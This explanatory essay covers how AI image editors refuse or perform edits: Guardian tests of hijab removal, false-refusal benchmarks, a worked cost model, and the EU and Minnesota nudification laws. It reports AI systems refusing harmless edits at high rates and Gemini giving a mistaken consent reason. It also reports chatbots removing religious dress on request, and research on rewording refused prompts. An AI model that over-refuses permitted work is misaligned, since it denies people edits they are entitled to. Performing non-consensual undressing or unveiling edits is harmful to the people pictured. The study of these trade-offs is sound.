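On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a small test in which reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked ChatGPT, Grok, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first, then showed her with uncovered hair when the newspaper asked for a more "western" look, according to Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*. Claude can't edit pictures, and said it wouldn't make this edit if it could.

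The Guardian also tried other garments. ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini also removed the habit, but it removed the turban only after the same change of wording. ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. Grok then offered to change the dress to underwear, which would seem to conflict with X's January rule if the woman had been real.

The newspaper had a real case in mind. In September a left-wing French deputy posted a photograph, captioned "Liberté", of a young woman in a hijab and a long dress crossing a street. The next day Julien Odoul, a deputy for the far-right National Rally, replied with an AI-altered version in which she had loose hair and wore a sleeveless top and trousers. The woman was a passer-by with no part in the argument, as SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts.

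A handful of requests can't show how often these products make such edits. Such software can also answer the same request differently each time. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) sent each of their face-editing requests five times to two image models, and found that OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Another reporter might have got a different answer about the turban on another day.

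### Skin as the dividing line

ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing the dress would expose the woman's body, whereas a hijab covers only the head. SmarterArticles concludes that these systems base their refusals on exposed skin. A chatbot's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, since the model generates a plausible explanation afterwards and may have no information about the filters around it. But other evidence supports this conclusion, such as X's rule for Grok, which was about "revealing clothing".

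A larger test in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same emphasis. The researchers sent several editors safe and unsafe pictures with identical written instructions. In the sexual category, OpenAI's editor accepted 60.4% of edits to safe pictures and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hateful category, it accepted 65.9% and 68.1% respectively, so it was no stricter with unsafe pictures. Developers have had many years to build nudity detectors, and it is much harder to recognise from pixels alone that a picture demeans someone.

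Screening for exposed skin makes sense because sexual fakes do great damage and software can detect them, but it reflects only one idea of what violates a person. According to SmarterArticles, WIRED reviewed 500 of Grok's images from January and found that users had removed women's religious or cultural clothing, or added it, in about 5% of them. Some of these edits also sexualised the women, but a filter that checks only for exposed skin would miss a picture like Odoul's.

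Some violations happen without a hostile user. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away the signs of it. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) adds that BBC Wales tested several AI tools and found that they removed visible differences from people's pictures. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, 22 of which replaced the hijab with generated hair. The more likely cause is that the models had learnt what a headshot usually looks like, not that companies had made a decision about religious dress.

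A company could add head coverings to its list of forbidden edits. That would have stopped the edits in the Guardian's test, but it would also stop a woman who no longer wears a hijab from editing it out of an old picture of herself. Claude's stated position, that it would not remove a real woman's hijab whatever the user's intent, has the same effect.

Gemini's first answer was mistaken in a different way. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), it refused the edit, citing "photos of real people" and the need for consent, although the picture showed no real person. Gemini made the edit when the wording of the request changed.

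### How often software refuses harmless requests

The main benchmark for false refusals in image models, *OVERT*, covers pictures made from text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They had a language model write the prompts, removed any that seemed harmful, and kept those that another model often refused. They also wrote 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison. The results below for harmless prompts come from a sample of 1,800, or 900 for ChatGPT.

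| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or turned into a safe picture |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary customers encountered, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so they are more useful for comparing systems. Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But DALL·E 3's programming interface was both safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX and less likely to refuse harmless prompts, so a company can reduce one error without increasing the other if its filter is good enough.

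DALL·E 3 also refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the interface. The image model was the same, so the service around it is probably the cause. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public.

Yang and colleagues tested edits, though with models that were already old when their paper came out in November 2026. They paired each of 660 pictures with nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. Three instructions were ordinary, such as adjusting the brightness, three were protective, such as blurring identifying details, and three were hostile. The researchers counted a refusal as false if it blocked an ordinary edit to a safe picture or a protective edit to any picture.

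By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image wrongly blocked 14.0% of edits, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini 11.5%, and Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor 4.7%. When the researchers ran the same Qwen model on their own machines, it blocked nothing and carried out every hostile request. This is a direct comparison of hosted and local use, and the whole difference comes from the service Alibaba built around the model. That service was not very good at telling hostile edits from legitimate ones, since it stopped only 7.2% of the hostile edits.

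The researchers also tried the six harmless instructions on 200 everyday photographs. Gemini blocked 3.6% of these edits and OpenAI's model blocked 0.7%. On the benchmark's safe pictures, which touch on themes such as violence or illness, the same instructions failed 10.9% and 7.0% of the time. Gemini was therefore about three times as likely to refuse an edit when a harmless picture had a sensitive subject, and OpenAI's model was about ten times as likely.

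Both editors also refused about one in five requests to make an unsafe picture safer. For example, a journalist who wants to blur the victims' faces in a photograph of an attack could be refused. This refusal protects nobody, because the unblurred photograph already exists.

### Artists, patients and women

False refusals affect some customers more than others. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) examined Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a filter that Hugging Face still gives away with its software. Women made up 35% of the original images and 52% of those flagged as unsafe, so images of women were flagged at about twice the rate of the others. Some of the extra flags may be correct, if the model tends to draw women in less clothing, but a woman restoring her own holiday pictures can't control that.

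Painters have a similar problem. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three nudity classifiers on a collection of artworks. Of the 81 works that all three flagged as unsafe, 75 showed a female body. Eleven were by Zinaida Serebriakova and only three by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54 works in the collection. A museum that screened its restorations with such a classifier would find some artists much harder to work on than others.

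Naming a particular group of people can also trigger a refusal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested text-to-image generation and found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The model refused a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people all three times. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of all requests, so Google's refusals were a choice or a mistake rather than a technical requirement.

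The evidence on face edits is harder to judge. Datta and colleagues asked for changes that would make AI-generated faces look like members of a given race and either "gay" or "straight". OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the set of faces, and refused requests for "gay" faces more often. Many people would want software to refuse both kinds of request, since the results relied on stereotypes, but refusing one more often than the other is a poor way to avoid prejudice.

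Products differ in which medical images they let doctors generate. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* examined generated pictures of patients with 14 diseases but had to leave out ChatGPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because their makers' guidelines prohibited such pictures. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, ChatGPT and Gemini produced images of skin cancers, while Microsoft's Copilot refused because of concern that people would diagnose themselves. That concern had some basis, since the images varied in quality.

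Some medical work needs pictures that a general-purpose editor may never accept. In *Augmentation AI*, Zeng, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of Stable Diffusion to predict the results of breast surgery and tested it on photographs of 30 patients. Adobe and Midjourney ban nudity, so they would have to refuse this work even if every patient had consented.

### One million edits

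The number of people a filter wrongly refuses depends heavily on how rare abuse is. Suppose that customers request one million edits, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are abusive, and that the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

The filter stops 950 abusive edits and misses 50. It also refuses 1% of the 999,000 legitimate edits, which is 9,990. So 91% of its 10,940 refusals affect people who did nothing wrong, even though it judges about 99% of all edits correctly.

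A filter like this typically scores each edit by how likely it is to be abusive, and the company blocks everything above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the company catches more abuse but also refuses more legitimate customers. The first and last rows below show the same filter at two other, hypothetical thresholds.

| Threshold | Abuse caught | Legitimate edits blocked | Abusive edits missed | Legitimate edits refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
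|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 | 71% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 150 more abusive edits but refuses 7,992 more legitimate ones, or about 53 for each abusive edit stopped. Lowering it again, from middle to low, stops only 40 more abusive edits and refuses another 39,960 legitimate ones, or 999 for each. Most people would decide at some point that the added refusals outweigh the abuse prevented, though they would probably disagree about where.

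The 91% alone doesn't prove that the middle setting is too strict. Someone who can't replace a lamp loses a few minutes, while a fake nude can harm a schoolgirl for years. Refusing ten or eleven lamp edits to prevent one such picture seems justified. Refusing 999 harmless edits is harder to defend, especially when some of the requests come from surgical patients rather than people redecorating.

A company could also use different thresholds for different kinds of edits, such as a low one for changes to a person's body or clothing and a high one for changes to furniture. The filter can use the mask to identify the kind of edit.

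The result changes where abuse is common. On the decoy tools that Bouchaud and Semenzin published, about 60% of requests sought to sexualise the person in the picture. With 600 abusive requests in every thousand, the middle setting would stop 570 of them and wrongly refuse four of the 400 legitimate ones. Hardly any legitimate customers would notice, so the makers of such tools can't use false refusals to justify having no filter.

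Yang and colleagues' results on everyday photographs suggest that 1% is a reasonable guess for the rate of wrong refusals in mainstream products. At Gemini's rate of 3.6%, a million edits would include about 36,000 wrong refusals. OpenAI doesn't publish this rate for its customers' edits.

### Yourself, an invented person and somebody else

Counting errors requires a decision about which edits are legitimate, and that depends largely on who is in the picture.

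When an adult edits a picture of herself, the person whose appearance changes is the one who asked. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to act or not act. A company has more freedom than a government to turn down work, but it can still be paternalistic. It might refuse to make a customer look thinner in a photo because it worries about eating disorders. The worry is sincere, but refusing the edit doesn't treat anyone's eating disorder, and a filter that blocks such edits could also stop a patient who wants to see the likely result of an operation.

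Children are different, because adults have a duty to protect them from some of their own choices. Editing a photo of oneself can also harm others, as when someone adds a bruise to their own face to support a false insurance claim. Refusing an edit for that reason protects the insurer, so it isn't paternalistic.

An invented adult has no privacy to lose, so consent can't be a reason for refusing to draw one undressed, although Gemini gave it as one in the Guardian's test. A company may still refuse because it wants a product suitable for schools or because its advertisers object. Customers would be better able to choose between products if companies stated these ordinary business reasons instead of citing safety. Wrongly allowing an edit is a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing one, since someone can upload a photograph of a neighbour and say that an AI model made it.

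The person pictured also has a claim to decide what she shows of herself and to whom. An edit that removes her headscarf can override that decision, as can one that removes her dress. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November 2026 over images that Grok allegedly posted beneath her photograph. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that the removal of her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". She also alleges that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on these allegations.

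Her claim can't be a veto over every picture, or politicians could forbid satire. Odoul's picture is a harder case because it was political speech by an elected politician, which democracies have good reason to protect. But the woman in it had only crossed a street, and Odoul could have made the same point with a drawing or a model who agreed to pose. There is less reason to use a person's body to make an argument when she has less to do with it. Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy, has filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor over the picture.

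All three kinds of edit can look the same to the company that receives the request, because the image file doesn't show whether the person pictured consented, and few people who want to humiliate someone will mention that the person objects. ChatGPT refused the edits Reuters requested in January, when the reporters said that the people pictured had not agreed. In October, the Guardian simply asked it to remove a hijab, and it did.

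### Reasons, appeals and proof

The easiest remedy is to give a reason for each refusal. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* collected some refusals that do this well. In one, ChatGPT declined to present drinking in pregnancy as safe, explained the medical risk, and offered to help with an accurate campaign. Photoshop users who had to guess why their edits were refused would have benefited a lot from a sentence like "the photograph triggered this, not your wording". Such an explanation does not reduce users' privacy, though it slightly helps people who are testing the limits.

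When a refusal comes without a reason, people reword their prompts. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite refused prompts more cautiously and checked the results by hand in two categories. Refusals fell, but only 66% of the rewritten sexual prompts and 44% of those about illegal activities kept their original meaning. A customer who rewords a prompt this way may therefore get a different picture from the one they wanted. *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes having software alter an unsafe picture instead of refusing it, which carries the same risk unless the company tells the customer what it changed.

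Appeals let a human reviewer recognize a wall that the filter mistook for something else. If one in ten of the 9,990 wrongly refused customers appealed, and each case took two minutes, reviewers would need about 33 hours for every million edits. Abusive users would appeal too, so the real figure would be higher. Customers would also lose privacy, because a stranger would look at the family album or the patient's chest. Appeals mainly correct mistakes about what a picture shows, because a reviewer is no better than the filter at determining consent from the picture.

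Checking that users are adults would let a company relax its rules on sexual pictures of invented people without letting children make them. It would not protect people in photographs, since adults can also use edited pictures to humiliate someone they know, such as a colleague. If the company keeps the identity documents, it also has a record of who made which sexual pictures, and a leak could ruin people who broke no rule. An outside firm could confirm that a customer is over 18 without passing on a name, but adults without identity documents would still be shut out.

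Requiring proof of consent addresses the right question but has greater drawbacks. For self-portraits, a phone could compare the photograph with its owner's face and send the company only a yes or no. This avoids a central store of faces, but the company has to trust a device the user controls. The check can't help with photographs of dead grandparents, or with group photographs unless everyone in them takes part.

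Professional customers may have an easier route. A company could verify a clinic or film studio once, require it by contract to keep signed consent forms, and ask to see them only after a complaint. The patients' names would then stay in the clinic's files, though their photographs would still go to the company's servers. A student film-maker with no studio would still have to use the filter for unverified users.

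## The EU ban of December 2026 and Minnesota's contested law

Until recently, companies decided for themselves how much proof of consent to require before editing a photograph of a person. The EU now makes part of that decision for them. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2026. Minnesota passed a harsher law in May, but a federal appeals court put it on hold two months after it took effect.

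The EU ban amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose Article 5 lists forbidden practices. Lawmakers added the ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely in response to what people had done with Grok. The same regulation postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The regulation came into force on 27 July, so companies had a little over four months to prepare for the ban.

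### Built to undress people, or merely able to

The amended Article 5 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Consent must be explicit and apply to "that generation or manipulation", so someone who posed for a nude photograph has not thereby consented to an AI version of it.

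Without safeguards, nearly every capable image editor could make such a picture. Lawmakers therefore applied the ban to providers, the companies that put a system on the market, in only two situations.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make this material. The websites that Indicator tested on the morning the ban began were intended for that purpose.

A provider of a general-purpose editor such as ChatGPT, Photoshop or Grok breaks the ban if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A result that nobody can reproduce would not count, nor would one that requires "significant technical modification" of the system. The safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

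A separate rule covers deployers, the AI Act's name for those who use a system. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that retouches product photographs with an unfiltered editor does not break the ban, even if the editor's provider does, and the agency isn't liable if the software produces a nude by accident.

However, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A stranger who undresses a graduate in her photograph for his own amusement therefore seems to fall outside the rule. National criminal law may still apply to him. According to the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, the ban doesn't prevent prosecution.

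### Which edits the ban covers

Suppose a photographer has a nude portrait of a client with a towel across his hips. She can brighten the picture or replace the studio background with a beach, because neither edit exposes more of his body. If she masks the towel and uses AI to replace it with skin, she needs his explicit consent because the edit exposes more of his body.

To apply this rule, software has to compare the picture before and after the edit, as Midjourney's moderator does. An exact mask makes this much easier, because the provider can show that an edit to the studio wall exposed nothing new.

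The same exception permits some changes to existing intimate images, and the recitals give "adding a text heading" as an example. Someone could therefore add a woman's name to a stolen nude photograph without breaking this ban, though sharing the picture may be a crime.

Clothing try-on is allowed if the result exposes no intimate parts, or if the person shown has explicitly consented. The same conditions apply to medical uses, such as simulations of a patient's anatomy. Medical professionals can also use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, such as in an emergency. This gives the surgeon from OpenAI's 2022 email a clear legal position in the EU, but it doesn't require OpenAI or Adobe to accept the surgeon's photographs.

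The ban applies only to realistic depictions of real people, though the setting can be implausible. It covers a believable nude of a prime minister standing on the moon, but not a cartoon of the same scene or a picture of an invented person.

Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok would also be outside the ban. The recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so the ban doesn't apply to an edit that puts a clothed woman in an opaque bikini unless it also shows sexually explicit activity. Nor does it apply to an edit that removes her hijab. X's January rule, which specifically mentioned bikinis, went further than the EU law.

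### A website and a download

The recitals list many possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering results and acting on complaints. The safeguards a provider can use depend heavily on how it releases the system, because the developer of an open model can't make other people run a filter or replace their old copies.

For a provider that keeps effective control through a website, the recitals suggest ways to follow and report misuse within privacy law. Other providers need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, and the recitals give open-source releases as an example. Black Forest Labs therefore doesn't have to recall every copy of FLUX, which would be impossible.

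The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 5. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, has raised concerns about what the ban means for open-source providers. A volunteer who shares an editor for free can't watch how people use it or pay for a team of testers. They also have to guess what counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of sexual images surely counts, but running it without its supplied filter probably doesn't, in which case an optional filter may not be an adequate safeguard by itself.

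It is also unclear whether a file of weights counts as an AI system. The original AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. On that reading, the law is clearer for the man with the photo shop than for Alibaba. He provides a system when he puts a website around Qwen-Image-Edit and offers it to customers, so he must have safeguards.

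He can reduce his risk by limiting what customers can ask for. The law takes account of a system's "user-facing functionalities", so a website with a text box that accepts any instruction is more exposed than one with a single button marked "repair creases". The button would also be simpler for most customers, but they couldn't use it for other edits the ban allows, such as changing an uncle's hat.

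### How good a safeguard has to be

According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden pictures. Neither the amended article nor the recitals give an error rate.

OpenAI's September tests show why that matters. About 0.5% of the hostile sexual prompts produced an unsafe image from its best model. A regulator could call that state of the art, or object that a customer who tries 200 times will probably succeed. Those prompts also covered more than nudification, so a regulator couldn't answer the question the law raises even with OpenAI's published figures.

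Lawmakers left the standard open because filters improve quickly and a fixed number would soon be too lenient. Since the duty is tied to the state of the art, when one company builds a better filter, its competitors have to catch up. This is good for people in photographs, but it favours companies that can afford the research, and a small provider may not learn that its filter was inadequate until a regulator decides so.

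Testing safeguards can itself create illegal material. The recitals allow legitimate testing for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, so a researcher's legal position may differ between Germany and Italy. For pictures of adults, the consent rule lets a tester use photographs of volunteers who have agreed to the possible results. That would remove the doubt about tests with AI-generated people, such as Indicator's.

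The recitals also address concerns about free expression. They describe the ban as "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable measures from general-purpose systems. They add that the ban shouldn't stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate such images. The description is fair, but courts use recitals to interpret a law and not as rules in their own right, so a nervous company may not want to rely on them.

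### Fines and supervision

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification website with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. Regulators can also order a provider to withdraw a system from the market, which is a greater threat to such a website if they can find the owner.

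The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, including websites that use someone else's model. The AI Office would supervise Grok. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the ban also covers Grok's separate app, because it applies to the AI system wherever the company offers it.

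### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota's lawmakers passed their ban by 197 votes to one. In February, three women had told a House committee that a man they knew had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture or nudifying one for them. To nudify means to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

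The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to organisations that support crime victims. The person pictured can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

The law has no exception for consent and no defence for a company with good safeguards. It does exempt software that requires a user's "technical skill", defined as a substantial application of individual skill and judgement in controlling the result. Retouching a photograph by hand in Photoshop clearly requires such skill, while typing one sentence into Grok doesn't. Masking a picture in Stable Diffusion, adjusting the strength and training an add-on may also require it.

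The exemption makes some sense because easy tools allow abuse on a much larger scale. But it does not protect the victims of skilled users, and Cui and colleagues found that a few such users can serve hundreds of people. It also nearly reverses the usual view that hosted editors are safer than local ones. A hosted service that rarely fails could face heavy penalties, while local software with no filter might be exempt because it is hard to use.

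Minnesota's ban uses the state criminal law's definition of an intimate part, which includes the groin and inner thigh. Partly for this reason, it covers some edits that the EU's ban does not.

| Edit | EU ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening an existing nude photograph | Not covered | Not covered |
| Realistically undressing someone who has not agreed | Covered | Covered |
| Realistically undressing someone who has agreed | Not covered | Covered |
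| Showing a fully clothed man in tight swimming briefs | Not covered | Covered, on the state's reading |
| Removing a woman's hijab | Not covered | Not covered |
| Predicting the result of breast surgery from a photograph of the bare chest | Not covered if the patient agrees | Probably not covered, since the original already shows the breast |

### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nudes of others without consent. Its complaint, quoted in MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026), is that the law punishes companies for "assisting in the creation of a substantial amount of protected speech". The company included satirical pictures of Donald Trump in scant clothing,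 and of Musk, as examples of what the law might forbid.

The dispute is partly about how strictly a court should review the law under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. For a content-neutral law, the state only has to show that the law doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

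In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the law regulates a function of a tool, not anybody's ideas. On this view, Grok is a product that xAI supplies, and the speech belongs to Grok's users. This argument has some force, since a company doesn't express an opinion by offering everyone an undressing feature. But whether Grok may carry out a request depends on what the resulting picture shows, which makes the law look more like a rule about content than the state admits.

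xAI also objects that the law bans pictures without nudity. The state answers that the harm lies in showing a part of someone's body that they chose to cover. A competitive swimmer photographed in briefs has made that choice, while a man photographed in a suit has not. This is a good answer about dignity, and it takes the bikini pictures more seriously than the EU does. It also confirms that the ban is as wide as xAI fears.

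Minnesota makes two arguments about satire that are hard to reconcile. It argues that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would believe it, and also that someone who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman can make the picture in Photoshop. If parody is exempt, the satirist shouldn't need Photoshop. A company gets no clear guidance from these arguments on whether its model may draw the picture, so refusing is the safest choice.

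On consent, the state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for most people, but not for someone who wants to see how her body might look after losing weight and would rather start from a clothed photograph than give a company a nude one.

xAI warned that the law would affect restored family photographs too, and the state replied that it doesn't reach them. On the wording, the state is mostly right, because repairing a groom's jacket exposes nothing. A torn holiday picture in which the model has to redraw a man's bare chest is less certain. But xAI's warning was mainly about what it would do to avoid penalties, and a company can block an edit that the law allows.

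Both sides rely on the same figures. xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and that there have been 244 arrests. xAI presents this as proof that it polices its users, while the state presents it as proof that existing laws and xAI's own rules aren't enough. The figures can't settle the matter without the number of harmless edits, which the state points out xAI did not supply. That number matters because xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

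### Two courts, and no ruling on free speech

On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, district judge Donovan Frank (2026) set a hearing for 19 August instead of blocking the law immediately. The two sides had failed to agree on an arrangement that would have preserved the status quo and allowed a slower schedule.

On 4 September he refused to suspend the law while the case continues. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He also reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. The state had pointed out that opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same starting date, went to court early enough for a ruling before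 August.

Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state won on timing and evidence of harm, so the ruling gives other states little guidance on whether they could safely copy the law.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, blocked the law while the appeal proceeds, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds, citing CBS Minnesota, that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Appeals judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such a block,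 so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether the judges doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the delay.

As of 5 October, the law was on hold and neither court had ruled on whether it is constitutional. The state had also asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit.

### Publishing, removing and making

The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, deals with a later stage by making it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI-made ones, without consent. It also requires online platforms to have a process for removing such images and to act within 48 hours of a valid request. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, the removal duty applies from 19 May 2026.

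If someone posts a fake nude of the graduate, the federal law lets her demand its removal. The law does not require the company whose model made the picture to prevent more of them, and it does little about a fake that its maker keeps on a phone or shows to friends.

xAI argues that laws like this make Minnesota's unnecessary. The state compares them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It notes that someone has to find a picture before anyone can remove it, and that more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. These are real weaknesses. On the other hand, a law about publication leaves editing tools alone, so it gives companies much less reason to refuse a harmless edit. It can affect lawful posts instead, because a platform with 48 hours to decide may remove a picture without looking into the complaint.

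Britain has gone further than the US federal government by making it a crime to create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, even if no one shares it. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban the creation and supply of nudification tools. A ban on tools designed for this purpose would resemble the EU's rule for systems intended to make such images, and would put less pressure on general-purpose editors than Minnesota's law does.

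### Why liability leads to wider refusals

Minnesota's penalties can make it rational for a company to refuse thousands of harmless edits. In the earlier example, a filter handles a million requests, 1,000 of them abusive. If all the abusive requests would break Minnesota's law, the 50 that the filter misses at its middle setting would carry a maximum penalty of $25 million. At the strictest setting, it misses ten, for a maximum of $5 million.

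The strictest setting saves the company up to $20 million in penalties and refuses another 39,960 harmless edits, a saving of about $500 per extra refusal. The state would not catch every missed edit or always seek the maximum penalty. But even if the company expected to pay only a thousandth of this amount, it would save 50 cents per refusal, and a single edit often sells for a few cents. The company has some reason to choose a less strict setting, because annoyed customers may cancel their subscriptions.

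Neither law penalises a company for blocking a harmless edit or gives the person wrongly refused a claim, so under these laws a company risks liability only for the edits it allows. The EU ban creates less pressure to over-block, because a company with adequate safeguards doesn't break the law each time a prohibited picture gets through. Since nobody yet knows what counts as adequate, a cautious company may still refuse more than the law requires.

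Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI disabled nudification in Grok for Minnesota users and added other limits that apply only in the state. Moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota rose by more than 10%. xAI's written policy already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, so the threat of penalties changed what the company did without changing that policy.

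xAI provided the figure to show the court that the law was a burden, and the figure doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were mistakes. Some probably stopped the edits that lawmakers had in mind, and if all of them did, the figure would support the law.

A company that restricts edits by location can also still be sued. A Minnesota court can hear a case if either the person suing or the company resides in the state. If a student in Wisconsin uses xAI's tool to make a fake nude of a classmate from Minnesota, xAI's block doesn't apply to him, but she could still try to sue the company. Courts may refuse to apply the law to something that happened in another state. To avoid that risk, a company can apply Minnesota's limits to the whole country, but people elsewhere would then have edits refused under a law their own representatives never passed.

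xAI could lose money to lawsuits as well as penalties. Five children have brought a class action against the company over sexual images that they allege Grok made from their photographs, and two families in Arkansas have sued over pictures of their daughters. According to the state's brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. Even with Minnesota's law on hold, xAI has financial reasons to refuse more edits than it did at New Year.
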